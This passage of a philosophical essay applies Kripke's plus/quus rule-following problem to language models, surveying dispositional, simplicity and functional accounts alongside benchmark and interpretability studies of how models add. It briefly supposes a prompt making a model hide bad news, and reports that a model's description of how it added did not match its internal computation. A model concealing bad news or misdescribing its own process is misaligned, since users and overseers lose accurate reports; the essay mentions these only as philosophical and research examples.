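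Rules of this kind still can't just be habits, or eating cereal dry would be forbidden too. Kaplan argues that explaining them requires a rich set of attitudes, and that theories of meaning based only on causes or dispositions therefore fail. But the attitudes that make it rude to eat with your hands can belong to other people. You can be rude without having any view about manners, and a chatbot can break a company's code of conduct in the same sense.

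John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith require much more. Haugeland is known for remarking that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), he argues that chess players must insist on the standards that make something a rook or a legal move, and refuse to tolerate violations. He takes this commitment to be the player's own stance, not a status that a community confers. Smith builds on Haugeland in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishing *reckoning*, the kind of calculation that computers do well, from *judgment*, which requires a system to care about the difference between its representations and the world, and to defer to the world when they conflict.

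This demand captures something that weightless rules leave out. It would be strange to describe people as trying to get things right if they didn't mind whether their beliefs were true. But caring can't settle *which* rule someone follows. A person who meant quus could care as deeply about getting the quum right as Jones cares about the sum. Caring about getting it right presupposes a standard of what is right, so it can at most explain why that standard is the person's own.

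### Taking a rule on

*Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following* (Hlobil 2026) describes a less demanding way for a rule to be someone's own. It distinguishes *falling under* a norm from *bringing oneself under* it. We can judge a sunset by a standard of beauty and a thief who rejects morality by moral standards, but neither the sunset nor the thief has adopted the standard. In an example from Robert Brandom, someone who raises an arm at an auction without knowing that this counts as a bid may owe money, but isn't following the rules of bidding.

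According to Hlobil, you are *intrinsically responsible* for keeping to a norm when you couldn't be doing what you are doing while sincerely rejecting that responsibility. If the child who left out "four" sincerely says she was singing a song, not counting, then she wasn't counting. Assertion works the same way. A liar can assert something without caring whether it is true, but someone who sincerely denies that their words were supposed to be true hasn't asserted anything.

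Hlobil also imagines someone following a trivial rule, not to step on the lines between tiles, for no particular reason. If they step on a line, they have to admit a mistake, but it needn't bother them. This counts against the idea that every rule-follower must care about the result. Haugeland could reply that he was describing what sustains a whole game or science, not what each move requires.

This test is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on sincerity. A chatbot's statement that it accepts or rejects a rule doesn't show whether it does unless the statement expresses the chatbot's attitude. Writing grammatically doesn't show that a chatbot passes the test either. Hlobil points out that native speakers can sincerely reject a grammatical rule that shapes their sentences, so in this sense even people don't follow the grammar of their first language.

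Hlobil also argues that nobody yet understands how intrinsic responsibility is possible. The problem resembles a regress that Immanuel Kant noticed. To follow a rule, you have to apply it to a particular case. If applying it means following a further rule, you have to apply that rule too, and so on forever. Kant concluded that applying rules takes a faculty of judgment that doesn't work by following rules.

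Hlobil argues that this way out creates a new problem. If I accept that my assertion "It is raining" should be true, I can't coherently reject every standard for deciding whether it meets that requirement. So I seem to be responsible for applying the norm correctly as well as for keeping to it. But applying it is another act for which I am intrinsically responsible, so the regress starts again. If people don't have to apply the norm at all, it is hard to see how they differ from people who merely fall under it.

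Hlobil has some sympathy for the idea that following a rule and applying it can be a single act that guides itself. A thermostat's feedback loop doesn't work this way, because its present state affects a later state, not itself. Hlobil leaves the problem unsolved. Chatbots may lack intrinsic responsibility, but there is no settled account of how people come to have it that could support this claim.

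### What each premise needs

Premise 1 of the argument against determinate goals is about what would satisfy a goal, so it relies only on the correctness sense. A model can have the goal of keeping its users informed without having a duty to pursue it or giving its users a right to complain, as with the burglar and the safe.

Premise 2, which makes content depend on rule-following, is more plausible if it means rule-following in the thin sense, in which even Boghossian's calculator follows rules. If rule-following required intrinsic responsibility, the premise would probably exclude too many creatures. Boghossian notes that infants and many animals have beliefs without language, and it is hard to see how they could accept or reject responsibility for those beliefs.

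Premise 3's claim about shared practices is most plausible as a claim about answerability, since being answerable requires someone who is entitled to challenge you. But the argument needs shared practices to fix correctness. Otherwise premises 1 and 3 concern different things, and the conclusion doesn't follow. A defender can close this gap by holding that the norms of a practice produce content, but must then explain how those norms select plus over quus. Premise 3's claim about contact with the world already concerns correctness, because it is about what words apply to.

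For premise 4, it isn't enough to show that nobody can hold a text-trained model to account. The model must lack whatever fixes correctness.

Promises and codes of conduct can bind in a different sense. A chatbot's output can violate a code in Kaplan's weightless sense whether or not the chatbot is answerable to anyone. But the chatbot itself is bound by the code, or by a promise to keep a secret, only if someone is entitled to hold it to that code or promise. A model could have determinate goals and still be unable to make a promise.

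## Answers that look only at the individual: dispositions, simplicity and function

Premise 3 of the argument against determinate goals is that facts about rules depend on shared practices or on contact with the world. It is false if some fact about Jones alone makes it true that he means plus and not quus. Since 1982 philosophers have proposed many such facts, and several would apply to a language model about as easily as to a person.

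### Extending a speaker's dispositions

Kripke objected that Jones's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for him to take in. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, replies that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that could never arise. A brittle glass would break if someone struck it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, and we don't conclude that it is brittle only near Earth just because it might decay on the way there. Similarly, Jones is disposed to go through certain steps when he adds, and we can ask what answer he would reach by repeating them often enough. Blackburn thinks that answer settles what Jones means, even if Jones would never repeat the steps so many times. A sceptic might suggest that Jones would do something odd with enormous sums, but someone could equally suggest that the glass is "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except in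 some untested circumstance. This doubt applies to dispositions in general, so it raises no special problem about meaning.

Blackburn also thinks that someone following a deviant rule would usually reveal it early. Suppose a foreman tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1000 and then four at a time, he may object at once, because he can't carry four. But this helps only if the deviation would matter to the person, and nobody would have a reason to object to a rule that departs from addition only at numbers nobody could reach.

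In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) relies on such numbers, which he calls *inaccessible*. He calls a function *quus-like* if it matches addition up to an inaccessible number and then diverges. A glass could have the same physical make-up on Alpha Centauri as it has here, so we can say what it would do there without supposing that it has changed. But Jones couldn't take in an inaccessible number without becoming a different kind of being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that he would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean that he has the potential to become world champion. The encyclopedia adds that Blackburn can't assume that Jones uses a "procedure", because using a procedure is already following a rule.

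C. B. Martin and John Heil defend the appeal to dispositions by pointing out that a thing can have a disposition that it would never display. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer stands ready to make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anyone drops it, yet the glass is still fragile. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to add inaccessible numbers, and only his short life prevents him from doing so. Boghossian answers that the sorcerer is external to the glass, whereas the limits on Jones's mind are part of Jones.

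This objection applies even to the modest claim that dispositions fix meaning in some way nobody can explain. If all of Jones's dispositions would be the same whether he meant plus or a quus-like function, they can't determine which he means. Boghossian concludes that if what we mean depends only on natural facts, it is indeterminate.

Language models have inaccessible numbers too, since a model can take in only so many tokens at once. But indeterminacy about sums that don't fit into the input would do little to weaken the idea that a model has goals. People who ask whether a model has the goal of keeping its users informed want to know about situations it could encounter. The model has dispositions in those situations, and the harder problem is to say which of its dispositions are dispositions to make mistakes.

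### Choosing which dispositions count

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) contains the most discussed recent attempt to solve both problems. Guardo (2021) explains how it works in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. Jones, asked for 1,091 + 2,906, adds one pair of digits at a time and arrives at 3,997. He would die partway through a long enough sum, but he has a disposition to do each step correctly. Warren calls these linked dispositions a *composite* disposition to give the sum, and Jones can have it without having a bigger brain.

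Guardo compares this to owning the bricks for a house, which is different from owning the house. Saying that Jones has the composite disposition just means that he has the small ones. If Jones also has a real disposition to give some other answer to a long sum, Guardo sees no reason why the small ones should outweigh it.

To allow for mistakes, Warren counts only answers that meet three conditions. Jones must give the answer in the overwhelming majority of cases, he must tend to give it again when he repeats the attempt, and nothing inside or outside him can be interfering with his thinking. If the answers that meet these conditions match addition, Jones means addition. If he says 115 when he is exhausted, he has made a mistake.

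The encyclopedia entry questions whether this avoids circularity. Suppose Jones means a quus-like function but keeps mistakenly giving the sum. He still satisfies all of Warren's conditions for meaning addition. To rule this out, the conditions would have to guarantee that Jones means none of infinitely many deviant functions, and it is hard to see how they could without mentioning what he means. Warren can fairly reply that, on his theory, meaning addition consists in having these dispositions, so nobody could have them and mean something else. An objector who insists that someone could is assuming that the theory is false.

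But this reply makes it more urgent to ask why we should accept the theory. Jones is disposed to answer one way when sober and another when drunk, and Guardo asks why only the sober dispositions fix what Jones means. It would be circular to reply that the sober ones give the right answers. Scientists can explain why water freezes at 0°C by identifying water with H2O. Guardo wants a similar explanation of how the favoured dispositions make an answer correct, and thinks Warren hasn't provided one.

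Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, shows that the condition about repeated attempts doesn't exclude every deviant function. One such function agrees with addition except on prime-numbered attempts at a sum (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). If Jones is following this rule and always answers 125, he goes wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so the proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero, and the deviant rule meets the condition just as addition does. Warren admits that some errors may occur even in normal conditions. Berg also asks what makes them errors, since dispositions in normal conditions were supposed to set the standard.

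Smith, who forgets to carry even when well rested, is a simple case of this problem. Henry Jackman would look at everything else Smith is disposed to do. According to the encyclopedia, Jackman thinks Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each word's meaning to a single disposition, and that they fail if all of a speaker's dispositions together fix all of the speaker's meanings. Suppose Smith writes 28 for 19 + 19, but gets 38 when he counts out marbles and is puzzled by the difference. Addition may then fit his behaviour as a whole better than addition without carrying does.

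This is the most plausible dispositional account of mistakes, because it relies on the kind of evidence that leads us to say that Smith is bad at adding. But its defenders have to say what "fits better" means without mentioning meaning, and the sceptic can reinterpret all of Smith's words at once, so that "count" means quount as well. Even taken together, Smith's dispositions also don't cover Boghossian's inaccessible numbers.

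Warren's account is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what counts as interference. For people, Warren appeals to the conditions in which human thinking evolved. Berg points out that this would explain why oxygen doesn't count as interference, although we would give very different answers without it. A language model has no evolutionary past. If a strange prompt makes the model hide bad news, we could count the prompt as interference or as one more circumstance in which the model has a disposition. We might define normal conditions as those the developers intended, but then the standard comes from the developers. Blackburn makes this point about calculators. A badly made adding machine can be physically identical to a machine built to compute a deviant function.

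Jackman's approach is easier to apply to models. A model that gives a wrong sum may also be disposed to explain carrying correctly, to find the mistake when it checks, and to use the corrected total afterwards. We can count all of these dispositions as evidence without first having to decide which conditions are normal.

### Simplicity

Many people first respond to the sceptic that someone who suddenly answers 5 has stopped doing the same thing, and Lewis thought they were right. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argues that nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to treat different numbers differently, so Jones intends addition. This requires sums to really be alike in a way that quums aren't. Lewis explained such likeness with his theory that some properties, such as having unit electric charge, are perfectly *natural*, and that others are natural to a lesser degree.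 Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because it involves doing one thing or another depending on the numbers. When several meanings fit everything a speaker does or would do, the most natural one is the most eligible to be what the speaker means.

This answers Boghossian's argument from inaccessible numbers, because addition is still the more natural function even where Jones has no dispositions. It also allows for mistakes, since a very natural meaning might be the best candidate even if it doesn't fit every answer. But Lewis would need to say how much misfit is acceptable, because adding each column and dropping the carries is also quite a simple function, and it fits Smith's written answers perfectly.

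Boghossian doubts that naturalness extends to arithmetic. Two particles with the same charge are alike in a way that helps explain how they behave, but he sees no obvious notion that covers both this likeness and the difference between two mathematical functions. Measuring naturalness by the length of a definition doesn't help, because the length depends on the language. Someone whose language had a basic word for quus would need an "or" to define plus.

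Kripke and Wright reject the suggestion that Jones meant plus because that is the simpler hypothesis. They point out that Jones can tell that 125 fits what he meant by "+" without working out which hypothesis best explains his past answers. According to the encyclopedia entry, Lewis's view faces a similar challenge, because it seems to make it mysterious how we know what we mean. Lewis can reply that he is describing what makes it true that Jones means plus, which needn't be how Jones knows it. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry. But we usually take a speaker's word for what they mean, and it is odd that Jones should have this authority if what he means depends on the structure of the world. A defender of Lewis can partly explain this authority, though not how Jones knows to say 125. Whatever makes Jones's "+" stand for addition presumably also makes his word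 "addition" stand for addition, so he speaks truly when he says that he means addition by "+".

James Shaw tries to keep Lewis's naive answer without his metaphysics. In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023), he argues that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way, in the everyday sense of those words, of continuing the clearly good uses we have made of "+". Wittgenstein's pupil is an obvious difficulty, since he thinks that writing 1004 after 1000 is going on in the same way. Shaw could say that the pupil is mistaken, just as someone can be mistaken about whether a fence is straight. The sceptic will then ask what makes our word "uniform" mean uniform and not something that fits the pupil's series. Lewis can answer that naturalness helps fix what we mean whether or not anyone has a word for it. Shaw needs uniformity to do the same, and it is less clear that an everyday notion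 can.

On either view, a model that has mostly given correct sums seems a good candidate for meaning addition. But simplicity can help us decide which rule something is following only if it is already following one. A program that prints random numbers isn't following a rule, even if its output happens to fit a simple pattern.

### What training favours

Neural networks seem to offer a physical version of Lewis's idea. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training examples, and a large network can represent a huge number of them. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels. Yet similar networks trained on the true labels did well on new pictures. So a network's ability to fit its examples doesn't explain why it handles new cases sensibly. Its design and the way training adjusts it also favour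 some functions over others that fit equally well. Researchers call this preference the network's *inductive bias*.

Suppose a network trains only on sums of numbers below 57 and then answers 68 + 57 with 125. To compute quus, it would have needed an extra way to detect larger numbers, and nothing in its training would have led it to develop one. The bias toward simplicity then explains why the network answers 125, but it doesn't follow that the bias makes 125 *correct*.

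Suppose a second network learns a shortcut that works for every sum in its training but loses a digit in longer sums. Its bias favoured the shortcut, just as the first network's bias favoured addition. If whatever the bias favours is correct, the second network makes no mistake by its own rule when it loses the digit. Boghossian requires that we be able to read off the correct use of a word from whatever gives the word its meaning, but the most we can read off from a network's bias is what the network will do.

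It is better to treat the bias as a ranking, as Lewis treats naturalness. The network's rule would be the highest-ranked function that fits its behaviour reasonably well, and any departures from that function would be errors. This allows for mistakes, but the ranking needs a justification. The functions a network learns easily may not be the ones that look simple to us. If we rank functions by how simple they look to us, the network's bias plays no part. If we rank them by how easily the network learns them, we need a reason to think that being easy to learn has anything to do with being right. Human brains presumably favour some functions too, so anyone who gives this kind of answer for Jones has to provide the same reason.

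### What a state was selected to do

Ruth Millikan's theory of content gives a reason to treat some of a thing's effects, and not others, as the standard for judging it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have them because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore what a heart is for, and a heart that can't pump is defective. Because the standard comes from history, falling short of it is still failure even when most things of that kind fall short. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, for example, though very few ever do it.

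In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan applies this to rules. When a female hoverfly passes, a male has to turn to intercept her, and the angle he needs depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. His nervous system produces roughly the right turn. A deviant rule could require the same turns as the ordinary rule at every speed his ancestors encountered, but a different turn at one speed they never encountered. His ancestors conformed to both rules. Millikan argues that only the ordinary rule explains how they caught females, because they never met the speed at which the two rules differ. A male that makes the deviant rule's turn at that speed is therefore making a mistake.

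This argument relies on simplicity again, since it assumes that a good explanation leaves out exceptions that explain nothing. But this assumption is more modest than Lewis's, because scientists rely on it whenever they explain anything. A problem that is harder to resolve is that the same history can support several descriptions of a function. The male's response helped his ancestors catch females by making them chase small moving specks, so its function could be described as catching females or as chasing specks. It therefore isn't obvious whether a male that chases a pebble has made a mistake.

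Guardo expects the question about favoured dispositions to arise for Millikan's theory too, since we can ask why the things that helped Jones's ancestors should decide what is correct for Jones. Millikan can answer that content needs only the kind of correctness that a heart fails to meet when it malfunctions, which involves no duty. That is enough for premise 1. Addition is harder to explain, because evolution didn't select anyone for adding large numbers. Millikan has to say that evolution selected general abilities to learn, and that what we learn through them acquires functions of its own.

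Training resembles natural selection in that it changes a network's weights in whatever direction would have lowered the penalty, so the network works as it does partly because of what earlier versions of it got right. But training usually changes one network gradually, with no population of rivals that reproduce. If selection requires competing variants, ordinary training isn't selection. Millikan's explanation, though, depends on a feature being there because of what it did, and training seems to meet that test. If the explanation also required competing variants, it would be hard to see how learning could give an individual animal's states new functions.

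If training does confer functions, those functions depend on what the training rewarded. In pretraining, a state that helps to predict what follows "68 + 57 =" might have the function of producing the sum, or of producing whatever people write there. These functions require different outputs when people often get a sum wrong, and pretraining rewards matching the text, mistakes included. Training on checked results rewards the correct sum, so it better supports the claim that the model's function is to add.

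Millikan's theory therefore conflicts with the part of premise 3 about practices, since hoverflies have none. It conflicts less with the part about contact with the world, because the hoverfly's ancestors succeeded by catching real females, while a text-trained model succeeds by matching text.

### The speaker's own sense of fit

Ginsborg thinks the missing element is the speaker's attitude to their own responses. Jones is disposed to say 125, and he also takes 125 to be appropriate, given what he did before. Ginsborg calls this sense of fit *primitive normativity*, because it doesn't derive from any rule or reason. The correct uses of "+" are then those that Jones is disposed to regard as appropriate. A mere mechanism may lack this attitude, and Jones can have it without belonging to a community.

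According to the encyclopedia, this still doesn't single out one rule. There may be a way in which Jones ought to go on, in Ginsborg's sense, but a pattern of appropriate responses seems open to more than one interpretation, just like a pattern of actual responses. If Ginsborg relies on Jones's dispositions to narrow down the interpretations, the problems about finitude and error come back. Smith, for example, may feel that 28 fits perfectly.

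Ginsborg can reply that the sense of fit was never meant to need interpreting. Jones simply takes 125 to be the way to go on, and Ginsborg thinks that explanation ends with such basic human inclinations. This helps with the demand for an interpretation, but it doesn't explain when someone's sense of fit is wrong.

Ginsborg's view also doesn't by itself settle whether a language model can follow rules. A model can write "yes, that fits", but this is one more response, and we would still need to know whether the model takes anything to be appropriate when it writes those words. Ginsborg appeals to inclinations that are distinctive of human nature, so her account gives us no reason to expect them in a language model, though it doesn't rule them out.

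### Meaning as a basic fact

Some philosophers conclude from this that we can't explain meaning in other terms and shouldn't try. McDowell thinks that once we stop assuming that whatever is in Jones's mind needs interpreting, there is no gap for a further fact to fill. Barry Stroud thinks the sceptic's demand can't be met, because the sceptic wants facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, and rules for what it would be correct to say given those facts.

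The encyclopedia's reply is that the sceptic can ask only what makes it possible for Jones's word to have a standard of correctness, without asking for a way into language from outside. Boghossian favours treating the content of *thoughts* as basic, but finds this implausible for the meanings of words. He also thinks that treating content as basic leaves a regress like Kant's unsolved, because Jones seems to need an inference to get from a rule to a particular act, and inferring is itself following a rule.

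Alexander Miller tries to stop this regress in *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024). He holds that a person trained in a practice of following rules of a certain kind can accept such a rule and apply it without any inference in between. On his view, to mean addition by "+" is to intend to use the sign in line with the relevant standard, and it is a basic fact about Jones that his intention concerns addition and not quaddition. Miller adds that Jones can have such intentions partly because he is human, since humans nearly always respond to the training in the same way.

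Miller's account doesn't really belong among the answers that look only at the individual, because it relies on training and custom. McDowell also appeals to custom. Someone could hold that meaning is basic without appealing to training or custom, but they could then say very little about who has it.

This is why the view leaves the case of machines open. A calculator, a child and a language model can all produce 125, and calling meaning a basic fact doesn't settle which of them means addition. Some non-reductionists think facts about meaning could differ even if all the physical facts were the same. If they are right, a complete physical description of a model might not settle what it means. Others, like Child, don't think their view requires this, but they still offer no formula for getting from physical facts to meaning. Miller's remark about human nature explains why training works so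 reliably on people, but it doesn't show that training could never work on anything else. McDowell can say that speakers who share a practice simply hear what the others mean, but it is disputed whether a language model is one of those speakers.

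## What the behaviour and the weights of a trained model settle

Jones's complete search through the facts about himself is a thought experiment, but researchers can nearly carry out such a search on a language model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on as many sums as they like, record every number it computes along the way, and change any of those numbers to see what happens. If all this doesn't settle whether the model is adding or quadding, the reason isn't a lack of data.

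### Machines and malfunctions

On pages 32 to 35 of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke considers someone who can't find a fact in Jones's mind that settles what Jones means by "plus". That person might point to an adding machine instead, and let "plus" stand for whatever function the machine computes. Kripke replies that "machine" could mean several things. If it means a program written on paper, the sceptic can reinterpret the program like any other instructions. If it means a program in the abstract, mathematical sense, it is no more help than the addition function was. If it means a physical machine, the machine is finite, so infinitely many programs agree with everything it can do.

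Physical machines also break down. Suppose a worn gear makes an adding machine print 115 for 68 + 57. We call this a malfunction because the designer wanted the machine to add. But another designer might have relied on the gear wearing out, and for that designer the same machine would be working as intended. Kripke concludes that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended as well as on the physical object. And once we know the intended program, we no longer need to examine the machine to find out which function the designer meant.

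Nobody designed a language model's weights in this sense. Developers write the training code, choose the data and hope the model will add correctly, but nobody wrote the steps the trained model uses to add. Nobody has a specification that gives the right value for each weight.

One kind of malfunction is still easy to define. If a memory fault on a server changes a weight while the model is running, engineers can find the error by comparing the weights with the original file. But if the weights run exactly as the developers released them and the model answers 115, there is no malfunction relative to the weights.

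With random sampling turned off, the weights and the software that runs them determine an answer to every sum short enough to fit into the input. The same weights can occasionally give different answers on different hardware, because small rounding differences can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. So the weights and software almost completely settle what the model *will* say. But if we also treat the weights as the standard for what it *should* say, no answer it gives by running them faithfully can count as a mistake, which is the error problem again.

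The developers wanted a model that adds, so their intentions could supply a standard. By that standard 115 would be a mistake, just as a thermostat can go wrong by its owner's standard. Showing that addition is the model's own rule would take a further argument. This approach also assumes that the developers have determinate intentions, but like Wittgenstein's teacher, they never thought about most of the cases their intentions are supposed to cover.

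### Whether every system runs every program

Hilary Putnam and John Searle defended a more radical claim, that almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Putnam's argument is in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock's exact physical state keeps changing, so we can label its states over four seconds $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$. A simple program might alternate between two states, A and B. If we let "A" stand for "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and "B" for "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. We could do the same for any other sequence. Searle's example, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), is a wall with so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor.

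David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels fit only what the rock actually did. A program also determines what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, which the labels don't cover. Chalmers found that requiring a system to match the program in those cases too isn't enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial inside it would still implement a great many simple programs. He therefore also required the separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

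These conditions exclude the rock, and they also rule out some programs for models. If a model answers 125 whenever we ask for 68 + 57, it isn't running a program for the original quus. But the conditions don't solve Kripke's problem about malfunctions. The machine with the worn gear satisfies all of Chalmers's conditions for running a program that includes the effects of the gear. Chalmers was explaining which program a system runs, but we call 115 a malfunction because the machine was supposed to run a different program.

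### Tests on new numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument to criticise the usual ways of testing language models. They argue that a high score on a fixed set of questions doesn't show that a model has acquired the intended rule. They propose testing whether a model can state a general rule and then apply it to new cases.

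One experiment paired 214 school mathematics problems with variants that have the same structure but different stories and numbers. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula $(a-b-c)d$ for her income, then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each.

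Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two open models from Alibaba, solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the variants directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a much wider gap. With 13-digit quantities, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The larger model's formulas were mostly correct. It found the right formula for 191 problems, and answered 181 of these correctly with the ordinary numbers but only 90 with the 13-digit ones.

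In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time. To add 95 and 17, you add the last digits, 5 and 7, write down 2 and carry 1. Then you add 9, 1 and the carried 1, write 1 in front of the 2, and carry 1 again. No columns are left, so you write the carried 1 in front and get 112. The models had to record every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers.

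Most of the model's correct answers didn't come from the rule. Barman and colleagues report that only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Even 24 may be too high, because they report in an appendix that a looser way of scoring the records "still yields no correct execution". For 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the digits correctly but wrote down 0 at every step, so its record leads to 100,000, yet it gave the right answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its recorded steps.

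The ten models in these experiments were all open models, and the largest had 70 billion weights. They had no tools, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' option to reason at length before answering. The strongest systems of 2026 do much harder mathematics. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. So the scores don't measure how well the best current models apply rules.

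Better scores wouldn't answer the sceptic either, because Kripke's argument applies equally to a model that never gets a sum wrong. Barman and colleagues also trained small models on addition and found that accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, which they say is what the plus/quus problem would lead us to expect. But Kripke's argument doesn't imply any particular score, and people usually fail when they try to add 35-digit numbers in their heads, which doesn't show that they mean quus.

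The researchers have a reasonable reply to this comparison. They allow that limits on memory or precision might cause mistakes, but expect a system that has learned the rule to get worse gradually. One of their models, Llama-3.2-1B, was trained on numbers of up to 15 digits and got 94% of such sums right. With one or two more digits, it got 0.1% right. This drop isn't much like the careless mistakes of a tired person, and it is good evidence about what the model can do. But the model's rule may be a quus-like function that departs from addition after 15 digits, or its rule may be addition and its mechanism breaks down there. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking at more wrong answers.

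Following a rule means acting because of it, so the records of the steps are more relevant to rule-following than the scores. Qwen3-32B's correct sums conform to the rule in its instructions, but for most of them the steps it wrote down can't have produced the answer. Either the model carried out the rule internally and wrote down the steps incorrectly, or something else produced the sums.

### Inside models that add

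In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in language models that do arithmetic. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. One neuron responds to results between 4 and 6, and the tokens whose probability it raises most include "5" and "005". No single neuron is reliable, but together they usually make the right answer the most probable. The researchers found no general procedure like the one taught at school.

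*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) found a slightly more orderly arrangement, in which models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, a bit like positions on a clock face. Some of these patterns track the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. Some parts of the model estimate the size of the sum, while others work out its remainders. For 68 + 57, the last digits show that the sum leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If the estimate puts the sum between 121 and 129, only 125 leaves that remainder.

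Anthropic found something similar when it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues describe one path through the network that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. The component for adding 6 and 9 also became active in texts without a plus sign, such as one where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

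Addition is a function, and any method that reliably gives the sum computes it, so these findings don't show that the models aren't really adding. People also add by combining estimates with facts they know by heart. The studies mainly help with predicting performance, since someone who knows which patterns the neurons cover can work out where the model is likely to go wrong.

Some of the findings bear on the sceptic's hypotheses. A model that computed the original quus would need an extra switch for large numbers, and researchers can look for one, which they couldn't do with Jones just by asking him what he meant. The component that Claude reuses for journal dates is also evidence against the hypothesis that the model adds in one kind of text and does something else in another.

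But looking inside a model doesn't remove the error problem. Suppose a model's neurons cover almost every two-digit sum and leave a gap at 88 + 79, where it answers 157. A full account of the neurons explains this answer as well as it explains the correct ones. Only someone who already takes addition as the standard can call 88 + 79 a gap.

Finding the right information inside a model doesn't show that the model will use it in new cases. Barman and colleagues tried to read the last digit of a sum from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary training on addition, they succeeded 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After extra training designed to bring out numerical structure, they succeeded 84.8% of the time, but the model still failed to add numbers a few digits longer than those it was trained on.

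### Several algorithms for one network

Describing a network as "estimating the size" or "carrying the 1" means matching its internal states to the steps of an algorithm. This resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock. Two papers from 2025 show that a similar problem arises in practice.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places. They also found several smaller parts of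 the network, each of which computed the whole function on its own, and several consistent interpretations of each part.

These results are about *how* the network computes a function, whereas the sceptic asks *which* function it computes. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and every description that Méloux and colleagues found gives the same answer to all four, so there is no untested case where a deviant rule could give a different answer. The results do challenge the view that the network's rule is whatever algorithm it runs, since there may be no single algorithm. The researchers suggest that we might not need one if an explanation lets us predict and control what a network does.

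Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a deeper difficulty. Researchers often test whether a network runs an algorithm by copying part of its internal state from one run to another. Suppose we think that some part of a network stores the carried digit when it adds. We run the network on 61 + 32, where there is nothing to carry, and copy that part into a run on 68 + 57. If the network then answers 115, as if it had forgotten to carry the 1, this supports the view that the part stores the carried digit. The test shows what the network would do if its internal state were different, so it partly meets Chalmers's demand.

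The test requires a map from the network's numbers to the algorithm's variables, and most researchers allow only linear maps, which are mathematically simple. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any kind of map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network can be matched to every algorithm. They also tested language models whose weights were still random. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models couldn't do it, but with a complicated enough map they scored 100% on the copying test.

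This theorem is closer to the sceptic's problem than the result about "exclusive or". A map is a way of reading the network's states, so it works like one of Wittgenstein's interpretations, and by the theorem an unrestricted search will always find one that fits. The theorem doesn't apply if the maps must be linear, but then someone has to explain why linear maps are the right ones. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence increasingly suggests that networks store some information non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as less of a problem for language models, noting that nobody has yet found a non-linear example of the relevant kind in a pretrained one. It connects the choice of maps with the question of which changes to a network should count as tests of what it computes.

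Trained and untrained networks do differ in the maps they require. As training went on, Sutter and colleagues could get a perfect match with simpler and simpler maps. A researcher could reasonably say that a network runs an algorithm when a simple map is enough, much as Lewis preferred the more natural of two meanings. On that view, a trained model runs some algorithms and not others, though the view still needs a way to measure simplicity. A faulty method can also be simple, like Smith's addition without carrying.

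### Deviant mathematical concepts

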